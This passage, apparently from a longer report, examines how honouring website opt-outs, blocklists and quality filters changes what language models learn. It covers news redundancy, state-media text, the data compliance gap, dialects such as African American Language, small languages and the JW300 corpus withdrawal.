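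But the copies tend to leave out detail. When one outlet copied another's article, it reproduced on average 9.4 percent of the text. The main finding of an investigation into a minister's expenses might appear on twenty sites, while the receipts and dates that support it, and the denials, appear only in the original. A model trained without the original could then learn the accusation but not the evidence, which matters if the accusation is in dispute.

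Deduplication also reduces this kind of redundancy. If 15 newspapers print the same agency report and deduplication keeps one, a developer who then honours opt-outs has a single copy with a 0.6 chance of removal. Rewritten or partly copied articles are more likely to survive deduplication, but they are also the most likely to omit part of the report.

### Official language on unrelated sites

Some institutions' text is copied so widely that blocking their own websites barely reduces how much of it remains in a corpus. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a deduplicated multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, for text matching about 620,000 examples of Chinese state-coordinated content. Some examples were newspaper articles that followed a script from the Communist Party's Publicity Department or another central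 body, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

The team compared these with nearly 190 million Chinese documents in CulturaX and counted a match when two texts shared enough five-word sequences. To check the threshold, two research assistants read pairs that barely passed it. One judged that 86 percent of the pairs involved copying, and the other judged that 95 percent did.

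More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent of the Chinese text, matched state-coordinated text. Only 0.13 percent matched Chinese Wikipedia by the same method. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched state-coordinated text ranged from about 3 to 24 percent, depending on the keyword.

Only 12.2 percent of the matching documents were on known government or news domains. Blocking all of these more than 3,000 domains would still leave about 2.7 million matching documents. Blocking the ten domains with the most matches would remove less than 1 percent of the total. Those ten include official news sites, but also the websites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer, and a site for reading fiction.

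The list of government and news sites was probably incomplete, so the true share on such sites may be higher than 12.2 percent. Most of the matches were partial. Many web pages combined unrelated material, and many matches came from standard official phrases that appear across the Chinese internet. The result therefore shows that the state's way of describing political events would survive a blocklist, because so many unrelated sites repeat it, but it doesn't show that most of the facts in any particular scripted article would survive.

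### Facts that few sites repeat

Local news has much less of this protection. In the French study, more than half of the documents from national newspapers, radio and television were about events that several outlets covered, but only 20 percent of those from local newspapers were. Cagé and colleagues explain that local papers cover matters that neither national outlets nor papers in other areas report. If only one local paper reports a council vote, and that paper has a 60 percent chance of removal, the report has the same chance of being lost.

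Some documents outside these groups shared a story with other documents. The researchers counted an event only if it had more than ten documents from at least two outlets, so a story that three papers covered might not qualify. When they dropped the ten-document rule, the share of all documents that belonged to an event rose from 33 to 47 percent. More than half still belonged to no event, including some editorials, opinion pieces and one-off reports that could matter a great deal on a contested question. Some local facts also appear in sources the study didn't cover, such as council minutes and court records.

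Personal testimony usually has even fewer copies elsewhere. The water authority's tables can replace the river levels posted on fenforum.example, the invented forum from earlier, but they can't replace a user's account of water entering her kitchen two hours before the official warning. Nobody has a routine reason to republish that account. If a reporter quotes it, a sentence or two may survive, but probably not the twenty replies from neighbours who say the same thing happened to them.

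Adding another general web corpus is unlikely to restore these facts. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that supported each trivia answer in five corpora, including C4, Wikipedia and a collection of pages linked from Reddit. Facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 means identical order. Letting a model look up documents while it answers makes it less dependent on copies of a fact in the training data, but the lookup has to find a document that contains the fact.

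In a dispute over the flood warning, the authority's timetable could survive on dozens of sites while the residents' evidence against it disappears with the forum. A model could then learn only the authority's side, even if every surviving statement is accurate.

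## What does a model no longer know when whole sites are left out?

A small model trained without the sites that refuse AI crawlers does as well on general-knowledge tests as one trained with them. This is the most direct evidence for the redundancy assumption, but the tests mostly cover facts that many sites repeat. Experiments on knowledge specific to the missing sources are more likely to show a loss, particularly in medicine and in smaller languages.

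### The data compliance gap

Fan and colleagues call the performance lost by honouring opt-outs the data compliance gap. To measure it, a developer trains one model on a whole corpus and an otherwise identical model on the same corpus without the opted-out sites, then subtracts the second model's test score from the first's. The gap depends on the test, the size of the models and how long they train.

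The team trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. One model's data came from all of FineWeb-Edu, and another's came from the 92 percent of its tokens that remained after the team removed sites that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. For a third model, the team also removed 1,158 news publishers, which took out about another 4 percent of the tokens. The table gives the average over ten standard tests and some of the individual results, in percent.

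| Test | Score from guessing | All sites | Without opted-out sites | Also without news sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten tests | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | about 25 | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 25 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 25.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 20 | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
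| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |

The model without opted-out sites scored 0.3 points higher on average, a tiny difference that comes entirely from Winogrande, which hardly tests knowledge. Without Winogrande, the differences are still tiny, with averages of 41.4, 41.1 and 41.4.

The team also used Pinocchio, a benchmark that sorts factual questions by type. One type draws on PolitiFact, a website that checks political claims. Removing the news sites did not lower scores on these questions or on questions about facts that change over time, although news should matter most for both.

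Removing the opted-out sites did lower scores on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on false claims written to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that medical and scientific sites supply many of the tables, and that newspapers help a model resist falsehoods. Both explanations are plausible, but each score comes from a single training run, and the ten general tests show how much scores can move for no obvious reason. The Winogrande result, for example, is not good evidence that newspapers make a model worse at pronouns.

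The team suspected that smaller news publishers were making up for the large ones that had opted out, so they tested this by removing news publishers from the data. Scores should have fallen if they were right, but stayed flat, and the team attributed this to republished articles and other kinds of site. Their list of publishers was incomplete, so some small newspapers probably remained in the data. Scores would also have stayed flat if the tests had never depended on news.

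### A thousand questions from the New York Times

A better test uses questions about facts that the excluded sites reported. Fan and colleagues took 12,800 *New York Times* articles from the corpus and had DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about details in them. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. The model trained on all sites scored 28.9 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for the one trained without opted-out sites and 27.3 percent for the one trained without news sites. The team concludes that honouring opt-outs causes "a loss of specific knowledge" from the newspaper.

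The scores are too close to support this. The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary with a different sample of questions. It is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 28.9 percent on 1,000 questions, it is 1.4 percentage points. If the models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 2.0 points. The observed difference of 1.4 points is only 0.7 standard errors, and two equally knowledgeable models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

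The models answered the same questions, which could make the comparison more precise, but probably not by enough. A difference of 14 questions would be significant by the usual test only if exactly one model was right on no more than about 51 questions. For two models that mostly guess, that number would be several hundred.

The team's other runs don't show a consistent loss either. A model that switched to the full corpus for its last 10 billion tokens scored 26.9 percent, lower than both models trained entirely without the opted-out sites. After much longer training, a model without the opted-out news sites scored 30.2 percent, and one trained with those sites added back at the end scored 30.1 percent.

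These results don't prove that the knowledge survived, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the original difference runs from a gain of 2.5 points to a loss of 5.3. Detecting a true loss of 1.4 points with reasonable reliability would take about 16,000 questions.

The models' training data may also have differed less than their labels suggest. Fan and colleagues put their compliant dataset, the text left after the opt-outs, at 4.5 trillion tokens. If the 100 billion training tokens were an even sample of a corpus that large, even the model with access to the *New York Times* would have been trained on only about one in 45 of its articles, and most of the questions would concern articles that were in none of the models' training data.

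The evidence about wording is somewhat stronger, because it rests on all 12,800 articles. The team gave each model the opening of an article and compared its continuation with the original. The longest exact match was on average 8 percent shorter for the model trained without opted-out sites. Publishers may welcome this reduction in copying, but we can't infer from it which facts the model lost.

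DeepSeek-R1 answered 99.0 percent of the questions correctly when given the article and 91.7 percent without it. The questions were therefore answerable, despite the small models' low scores. The large model may have learned the facts in training, or it may have worked out the answers from the options. Nobody outside the company knows whether its training data included the newspaper, so its high score doesn't show whether a model trained without the newspaper would still learn the facts.

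### Adding sources back late in training

Training every model from scratch is expensive, so Fan and colleagues also tried a cheaper design. They made several copies of a model trained only on compliant text. One copy finished its training on more of the same text, and each of the others finished on that text plus opted-out sites from one field. During this final stage, called the cooldown, the adjustments to the model gradually shrink.

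The added sites came from the 50 largest exclusions. The news set included the BBC and the *Guardian*, the medical set included WebMD and JAMA Network, and the mathematics and science set included Stack Exchange and Elsevier. The scores are from after 1.7 trillion tokens, the last 100 billion of which came from the cooldown.

| Sites added back | Questions from Reuters articles | Facts that change over time | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Health and science claims | SciQ (school science) |
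|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 44.5 | 90.0 |
| News | 64.6 | 54.1 | 61.2 | 44.7 | 90.2 |
| Medicine | 65.1 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 46.9 | 90.0 |
| Mathematics and science | 65.3 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 45.6 | 90.0 |

The news sites raised the score on facts that change over time by 1.3 points but lowered the Reuters score by 0.5. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the news sites added 1.2 points on the changing facts, but the medical sites added 1.3, so the gain may have little to do with news.

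Adding the medical sites raised both scores in their field. The 1.6-point gain on PubMedQA is weak evidence because it may amount to just eight questions. All the published scores on that test are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if it had 500 questions. The 2.4-point gain on health and science claims is more persuasive, though adding mathematics and science sites also raised that score by 1.1 points. In the shorter run, adding the medical sites raised the claims score by 0.6 points and lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4.

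The experiment suggests, but does not establish, that open sites don't fully replace the medical ones. The news result is even weaker evidence because so little news was added. The medical set held about 10 billion tokens and the news set about 1 billion, and the team mixed each in at its natural share of the corpus. For news, that share is roughly 0.02 percent of a 4.5-trillion-token dataset. A cooldown of 100 billion tokens would then include only about 22 million tokens of restored news, which is very little text for learning what ten large publishers produce.

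### Why general scores hardly move

Most of the ten general tests would not detect the loss of a fact that appears on only a few sites. If 1 percent of a test's questions depended on excluded sites and the model lost all those facts, its score would fall by at most 1 point. Winogrande scores differed by 5 points between models, and no such loss could explain the difference.

A small model also has little knowledge to lose. If the 1.5-billion-parameter models guessed whenever they didn't know an answer, a score of 32 percent on MMLU means they knew roughly 9 percent of the answers. They scored barely above chance on CommonsenseQA. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that larger models memorise more readily, and that their models were too small to reliably test specialised knowledge in mathematics and science.

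The experiment's corpus, FineWeb-Edu, contains pages that a classifier had selected for their educational value, which excluded much of the web's gossip, argument and local chat before anybody checked for opt-outs. The remaining pages suit tests of school subjects well. When the team sorted the documents by topic and format, removing the opted-out sites barely changed the mix, apart from a smaller share of news articles and science and technology pages and a larger share of personal blogs. An experiment on a broader corpus might find a larger gap, or at least a different one.

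Both models were also trained on the same amount of text. A developer with plenty of spare text can replace an opted-out page with another, and the model still learns grammar, common facts and how to answer questions, but a developer working in a language with little text may have no replacement.

*Deep Ignorance* is a useful comparison because it describes a deliberate attempt to keep knowledge out of a model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to filter out material related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped 8.42 percent of the documents from the main training stage and 9.36 percent from the final stage. This left too little text, so the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents twice.

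The team then tested the models on 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, leaving out the four closest to biology, and on three tests of language and common sense. They saw no apparent drop, even though the strict filter had removed nearly everything the model could have learned about a field. When the team scored each possible answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives, the strictly filtered model fell to chance on questions about the removed topics.

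This supports developers who say they can drop a lot of text without damaging a model's other abilities. It also means that unchanged general scores can't show that the missing text was redundant. But the filter worked by topic, removing the matching documents it found on any site. Removing one website would usually cause a smaller loss, because other accounts of the same subject remain.

Multiple-choice tests can hide losses in another way. In the original version of the weapons test, a model that always picks the longest of the four options scores 46 percent. A model can learn that trick without learning any biology, so a developer who compares only multiple-choice scores could underestimate how much knowledge was lost.

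Benchmark designers sometimes remove the relevant questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) describes a cleaned-up version of a test of short, obscure factual questions. Its designers dropped every question whose reference pages belonged to publishers that had opted out of AI training, which cut the set by 30.4 percent, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They explain that some of the answers might appear on only a few websites.

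The decision is considerate towards publishers, but it removes many of the questions most likely to show what a model loses when sites opt out. The 30 percent is also much higher than the 8 percent of tokens that Fan and colleagues removed. People who write factual questions tend to cite well-known publications, which the previous sections found are the most likely to refuse crawlers. The answers may still exist on other sites, so the 30 percent doesn't measure the share of facts lost.

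A more sensitive experiment would remove the text that carries particular facts, then test the model on those facts. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) did this with Persian text used to continue a model's training. Removing the evidence for a fact lowered the model's recall of it, while removing a similar amount of text at random barely changed accuracy. So the average could change little after an 8 percent cut even if the model became much worse at recalling facts from the removed text.

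The same study found that deleting only the passages where a fact's two parts appeared together was not enough to make the fact unseen, because other passages still contained clues. This supports the case for redundancy, since a model can sometimes infer a fact that no remaining page states outright.

### Removing one kind of source at a time

An older experiment used broader categories. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) divided the Pile corpus into nine kinds of source and trained a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model without each one. They then gave all the models the same extra training in answering questions and compared them on 27 sets of questions. The table shows the change relative to a model trained on all nine kinds.

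| Source removed | Share of the corpus | Change on questions from the same field | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −6.2 (web) | −4.8 |
| PubMed | 15% | −5.8 (biomedical) | −1.2 |
| Academic papers | 13% | +2.2 (academic) | +0.2 |
| Books | 7% | +1.0 (books) | −2.7 |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −1.3 (Wikipedia) | −0.3 |

Removing academic papers didn't lower the model's scores on academic questions, but removing Common Crawl lowered them by 5.9. The researchers hypothesize that ordinary web pages and books contain much of the same information as the papers. PubMed, a collection of biomedical research, was much harder to replace. Removing it lowered biomedical scores more than removing Common Crawl did, although Common Crawl was nearly twice as large.

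Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. For example, removing social media, about 1 percent of the corpus, raised academic scores by 3.5. But removing PubMed caused the largest loss in the biomedical column, which agrees with the medical result Fan and colleagues reported two years later. General web text seems to be a poor substitute for detailed medical research, at least for small models.

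This experiment removed entire categories, so it exaggerates what most blocklists would do. A developer who blocked one medical publisher would still have the others. Here too, the damage didn't follow the amount of text removed. The books contained about half as much text as the academic papers, but removing them did far more damage on average.

### Newspapers in smaller languages

English has so many websites that several can usually provide the same fact. Norwegian has far fewer, and Norway's government wanted to know how much publishers' text contributed to a language model before deciding how to compensate authors. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without publishers' books and newspapers, then tested the models on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions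 about the world.

Adding all the books and newspapers raised the average score by 6.73 percent. The team also took the model trained without them and trained it further, which raised its score by 6.37 percent when the added text was newspapers alone and lowered it by 1.40 percent when it was fiction. Both versions received the same amount of extra training, so the newspapers' advantage over fiction must come mostly from their content, though part of the 6.37 percent could still reflect the extra training.

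The 6.73 percent figure may not be due to the publishers' text alone. The larger corpus held 82 billion words and the smaller one 40 billion, and the publishers' text accounted for only about 26 billion of the difference. Much of the rest was foreign-language text that the team added to keep the balance between languages. The figure also averages tests of style, grammar and reading with tests of knowledge, so it doesn't show how many facts the publishers supplied.

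The publishers' text made very little difference when the team started from Mistral 7B, a model that had already trained mainly on English. On world knowledge, the version without the publishers' text ranked slightly higher. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that Mistral may have already trained on so much text that more added little, or that its undisclosed training data may have included similar material. If it did, both versions had trained on such material, so comparing them couldn't show the effect of leaving it out.

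Another result from the project is evidence of redundancy. Some rights holders later objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, so the team removed about 1 billion words, or 2.5 percent, from the smaller corpus and trained again. The new models performed about as well as the old ones. This removal left other newspapers in the corpus, so it is closer to what a typical blocklist does than removing every publisher at once.

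*Reading the News* (Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2026), a newer study from Sweden, looks more closely at facts. It used 14.6 million articles from the publisher Bonnier News, about 8.5 billion tokens, to continue training two existing models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. One version of the smaller model trained only on the articles. Questions with fixed answers were scored on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

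The small model's score rose from 15.8 to 31.3 on questions about Sweden and from 51.1 to 60.3 on Swedish general-knowledge quizzes, but it fell from 49.0 to 21.2 on a Swedish translation of MMLU. A developer who looked only at MMLU would conclude that training on newspapers had made the model less knowledgeable.

Both changes are real. Training on a single kind of text makes a model forget other things, and MMLU covers subjects that Swedish newspapers rarely explain. The team reduced the forgetting in the 8-billion-parameter model by mixing in code, English and general Swedish text and by using a method that limits how much training can alter the model. Its score on questions about Sweden rose from 20.6 to 42.2, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.1 to 53.3. The added Swedish text included Wikipedia, so the newspaper articles may not account for all of the gain.

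The Swedish gains are far larger than the 1.3 points that restored news added on changing facts in the cooldown experiment by Fan and colleagues. One reason may be the amount of text, since even a single pass through the Swedish articles contains nearly 400 times as many tokens as the estimated 22 million in the restored English news. The Swedish tests also match their source much better. The result shows that the newspapers contained a lot that the models hadn't learned, but not that removing those newspapers from a general corpus would halve a model's knowledge of Sweden. They would be a small part of such a corpus, and a model might learn much less from them.

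*PashtoCorp* (2026) tested the effect of removing Wikipedia from a corpus of Pashto, a language spoken mainly in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Wikipedia supplied only 0.7 percent of the documents, but when the researchers left it out and briefly retrained a small model, the model's score for recognising names of people, places and organisations fell from roughly 20 percent to 10.3 percent. Almost all the names in the test still appeared elsewhere in the corpus, so their presence alone was not enough to prevent the drop. The training lasted only 400 steps and the test came from Wikipedia, so longer training and a different test might well show a smaller loss.

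### Larger models and looking things up

None of these experiments removes opted-out sites from the training data of a model close in size to the leading ones in 2026. *Apertus* describes larger models trained without those sites, but comparing them with other developers' models can't isolate the effect of the opt-outs. In the Swedish study, the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model scored 18.4 on questions about Sweden, and the original Ministral model of the same size scored 20.6. The two models differ in many other ways, so the opt-outs may not have contributed to the gap.

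A proper comparison would need a second large model trained on the same data with the opted-out sites put back. Such a model could be built using resources published by Fan and colleagues, who list more than 487,000 English-language domains and 333,000 multilingual ones that restrict AI crawlers and tag the affected documents in three public corpora. Greater model size could increase or reduce the loss of knowledge, since a larger model needs fewer copies of a fact to learn it but also learns more rare facts that could be lost.

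A model can make up for some of the missing knowledge by looking things up. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about the removed topics well when given a relevant passage. But if a site has opted out of training, its pages may be unavailable for lookup too. *SimpleQA Verified* notes that Google-Extended, the setting site owners use to refuse Google's AI training, also controls whether Gemini models can use a site's pages to support their answers. A newspaper that opts out this way is therefore missing from both the text that trains future Gemini models and the pages they can consult.

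## Whose dialects and languages are lost?

A dialect can disappear from a corpus even if every fact its speakers recorded survives. In African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people, "he be driving" means that he drives regularly. A standard English version of the sentence keeps that fact but loses the verb form.

Excluding sites threatens dialects less than facts in one respect, because a model can learn a dialect's grammar from pages on any subject but can learn a particular fact only from pages that state it or give clues to it. The risk to a dialect depends on how many sites people write it on. If they use thousands, excluding a hundred probably won't matter, but if they mostly use three social networks and all three refuse access, nearly all the text in that dialect could be missing from the training data.

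The available studies show whose pages other kinds of filter remove, but not what happens when a whole site goes.

### Website owners by occupation and region

The study closest to domain exclusion, *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024), sorts 10.3 million websites from Common Crawl by who runs them. Each site has an "about" page in English, and the researchers used software to work out from it whether a person or an organisation ran the site, where they were based, and what individual owners did for a living. They then ran one other random page from each site through ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English.

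To compare most of the filters, the team removed the 10 percent of pages that each filter scored lowest. A filter that affected all groups equally would remove 10 percent of each group's pages. A quality filter that favours text resembling pages linked from Reddit removed 31 percent of home inspectors' pages and 26 percent of estate agents'. When the team instead kept only the 10 percent of pages that this filter scored highest, 43 percent of game developers' pages and 35 percent of data scientists' remained.

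Much of this is a preference for certain subjects, since Reddit users presumably link to more pages about games than about house inspections. But people in different jobs also write differently, so a filter that selects subjects also selects ways of writing. The team found that quality classifiers had a small but significant tendency to give lower scores to writing by people in less prestigious occupations.

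Filtering removed a smaller share of informal writing than the team expected. A set of rules targeting very short or repetitive pages, among others, removed 25.9 percent of individuals' pages and 28.3 percent of organisations'. They removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages and 16 percent of counsellors', probably because jewellery designers rely more on pictures.

The differences between regions were clearest in the filters that detect English. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. This is partly because many Eastern Asian sites list products and equipment, a subject that scores badly everywhere. But Asian pages still scored lowest on all four detectors after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject and length. The detectors sometimes failed to recognise English that was full of local names, and some pages did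 mix English with another language. A developer who wants only English may be happy to lose the mixed pages, but the model then trains on fewer examples of how bilingual people write.

The study tested only one page from each site, so it can't show how many sites would lose all their pages. The team had also discarded pages that a language detector rated less than 50 percent likely to be English, which probably removed some of the least standard English before the test. Still, the dataset would make domain exclusion fairly easy to test directly. A researcher could check the 10.3 million addresses against a blocklist, or download their robots.txt files, and calculate the losses by occupation and region.

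### African American Language

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) measured losses by dialect in C4, a corpus whose developers had deleted every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. The researchers sorted pages by dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data on race and ethnicity for the places the tweets came from.

The word list removed 42 percent of the pages that the program classed as African American English (another name for African American Language), 32 percent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and only 6.2 percent of those classed as White-aligned English. Many of the deleted pages were harmless. In a sample of 100,000 of the deleted pages, only 31 percent fell into groups that were largely sexual, and other groups concerned medicine, science, law and politics.

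C4 would contain little African American Language even without the word list. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used the same program to look for the dialect in 12 corpora. The dialect accounted for 0.07 percent of pages in C4 and 0.11 percent, or about one page in 900, in a version made without the word list.

The dialect's share of RefinedWeb was 0.12 percent. This suggests that RefinedWeb's domain blocklist removed less of the dialect than C4's word list did, but the corpora differ in too many other ways to be sure. FineWeb reuses part of RefinedWeb's URL filter, and only 0.03 percent of a FineWeb sample was in the dialect.

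FineWeb-Edu had the lowest share of African American Language, at 0.0009 percent, or about one page in 113,000. The models that Fan and colleagues trained on this corpus had almost none in their training data even before opt-outs, so their steady test scores don't show whether opt-outs affect it.

Even these shares are probably too high. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers trained in linguistics to read 1,054 of the texts the program had picked out. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the texts the program rated 50 to 60 percent likely to contain it, but in only 23 percent of those it rated above 90 percent. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and musicians' names. This also casts doubt on the 42 percent figure from Dodge and colleagues, because some of the pages the word list removed may have been explicit lyrics or search spam rather than everyday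 writing.

Some of the surviving text is a poor guide to how people speak. About 12 percent of the C4 pages classed as African American Language shared substantial wording with hip-hop lyrics. The annotators judged that 51 percent of the C4 texts in which they found features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a person, and others came from company social media accounts imitating the dialect.

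The word list also changed which grammatical features were most common in the remaining text. Leaving out "is", as in "he running", was the feature detected most often in C4 without the word list, but was far less prominent after filtering. Two corpora with the same number of pages in a dialect could therefore teach a model different versions of it.

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web pages in African American Language and in the English associated with White Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American Language pages. Within the dialect, 11 of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics and tweets. Such transcripts are rare online, so the team suggested that the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of pretraining data more than filtering does.

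If they are right, domain exclusion could be a bigger threat than any of the filters they tested. People write informally on forums and social media, and these sites account for much of the recent increase in sites refusing AI crawlers. RefinedWeb's developers blocked Reddit outright. The filter tests don't show how much everyday African American Language comes from each website, so the size of this threat is unknown.

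### Mentions of women and transgender people

Filters can remove text about groups as unevenly as text by their members. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the people named in samples of Common Crawl, though they did not test a domain blocklist. The table shows the percentage of sentences naming each group that four of their seven filters removed. The researchers' term "post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

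| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Resemblance to Wikipedia and similar sources | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Resemblance to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The quality filters removed far more text than the word lists did and, unlike the lists, removed a larger share of the sentences about men than of those about women. Women accounted for about 21 percent of the mentions before filtering. If mentions fell at the same rate as sentences, that share would stay at about 21 percent after the list of sexual terms was applied and rise to about 25 percent after the Reddit-based filter. The imbalance before filtering was much larger than either change, since two thirds of the mentions were of Western men.

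These figures cover only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. They are weak evidence of how much ordinary women's writing each filter removes.

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested seven filters: two word lists, two classifiers and three programs that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs. Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to keep each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those that the filters flagged. Their most common reason for keeping a sentence was that it contained practical information, but they also wanted to keep some because they represented a group or gave first-person testimony.

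The 88.5 percent figure is probably not a good estimate for flagged text in general. The team oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and mistakes are likely to be more common among these. The students also disagreed on 15 percent of the sentences, and a more varied group of readers might have disagreed more.

The same study found that, among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the list of sexual terms flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. This suggests that when a filter flags writing about transgender people, sexual vocabulary is usually involved. The percentages don't measure how much of all writing about transgender people the list would remove. If the people or programs that compile an adult blocklist rely on similar vocabulary, they could mistakenly add an entire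 support site, including pages that contain none of the words.

### Languages with few websites

Speakers of a small language may depend on a handful of websites for much of the text available in it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured one part of this dependence by matching web corpora against a list of state media sites. They define state media as any news outlet that a government owns, runs or heavily influences, including public broadcasters with editorial independence. The table gives some of their results for the multilingual corpus FineWeb-2. The numbers of state media pages are calculated from the other two columns.

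| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | State media pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 30,000 |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 160,000 |
| Māori | 167,000 | 6.8% | 11,000 |
| Scottish Gaelic | 222,000 | 6.4% | 14,000 |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 7 million |
| Mandarin Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 1.3 million |

Blocking all state media sites would remove more than a sixth of Uyghur pages but only one in 500 Chinese pages. Waight and colleagues found that official Chinese phrases also appear on a huge number of unrelated sites. Uyghur has far fewer pages where sentences from the blocked sites could still appear.

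A developer might block state media to keep propaganda out of a model, but a rule against state ownership would also block editorially independent outlets. All the Māori and Scottish Gaelic state media pages come from outlets rated editorially independent in State Media Monitor, the database the team used. At least 58.5 percent of the Uyghur pages and 59.9 percent of the Belarusian pages come from outlets under government editorial control.

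A rule that blocks state-controlled outlets would still depend on how someone classifies each outlet. In 2025, State Media Monitor changed its rating of the US agency that oversees Voice of America from independent to controlled. A developer who used the database to choose which sites to block would have kept Voice of America in 2024 and blocked it in 2025, removing even the articles it published while the agency was rated independent.

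That decision would affect English very little but could matter a great deal in some other languages. Palen-Michel, Kim and Lignos (2022), in *Multilingual Open Text Release 1*, collected Voice of America's articles in 44 languages and found that they contained more text than Wikipedia in 13 of them. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and Ethiopia, Voice of America had 7.6 million characters to Wikipedia's 150,000, and in Northern Ndebele it had 31.6 million while Wikipedia had none. Other websites publish in these languages too, so the comparison doesn't give Voice of America's share of all the text, but it does show that Wikipedia couldn't replace Voice of America in a corpus.

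Independent broadcasters can also disappear because they opt out, as Li and colleagues found in recent English crawls. FineWeb-2 covers the web only up to mid-2024, so the Māori and Scottish Gaelic figures may not reflect later opt-outs.

### The withdrawal of JW300

JW300 is a rare documented case of researchers losing access to one website's text in hundreds of languages. *JW300* (Agić and Vulić) describes a corpus of 1.48 billion tokens in more than 300 languages, all from jw.org, the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses. Most of the text came from the group's magazines, *The Watchtower* and *Awake!*. Volunteers and staff had translated the same articles into many languages, so researchers could match sentences across them and train translation systems. The corpus included over 100 African languages, and *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) ranks jw.org as the second-largest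 source of text for African languages, after the Bible.

The corpus came out in 2019 and soon ran into copyright problems. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, asked CIPIT, a law centre in Nairobi, whether its members could use the text. Teresa Hackett of Electronic Information for Libraries, a non-profit organisation, says CIPIT found a notice on the website forbidding text and data mining. CIPIT then asked the Jehovah's Witnesses for permission on Masakhane's behalf, and they refused. CIPIT's *AI for Good*, a case study of the project, reports that Masakhane stopped using the corpus and turned to text that communities produce themselves.

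Accounts of the withdrawal are not entirely consistent. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) reports that OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, removed JW300 after a legal audit confirmed that it broke the website's terms of service. *Modeling the Sacred* (Hutchinson, 2024) dates the advice to Masakhane to 2023, but Palen-Michel and colleagues had already reported in 2022 that the corpus was unavailable because its distributors lacked permission. If both dates are right, the audit that led to the removal must have been separate from that advice and earlier.

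A developer who looked only at total size would barely notice the loss of JW300, which contains about 0.01 percent as many tokens as FineWeb. Divided evenly among 300 languages, though, it would provide nearly 5 million tokens for each, a lot for a language with few other websites.

jw.org stayed online after the JW300 corpus was withdrawn. Hutchinson cites an audit of an early version of MADLAD-400, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl, which found significant amounts of Jehovah's Witnesses text in 37 languages. A developer could therefore still train on the site's text without using JW300, unless a blocklist excluded the site or the developer honoured the owners' objection to data mining.

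Depending on one site also causes problems when the site isn't blocked. *Toward More Meaningful Resources for Lower-resourced Languages* (2022) describes a model trained on JW300 that often filled gaps in sentences with biblical names. The sentences were grammatical, but the model had learned the subject matter of a religious magazine along with the language. Blocking jw.org would prevent this only if enough other text remained for the model to learn the language.

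## Which political viewpoints go, and which stay?

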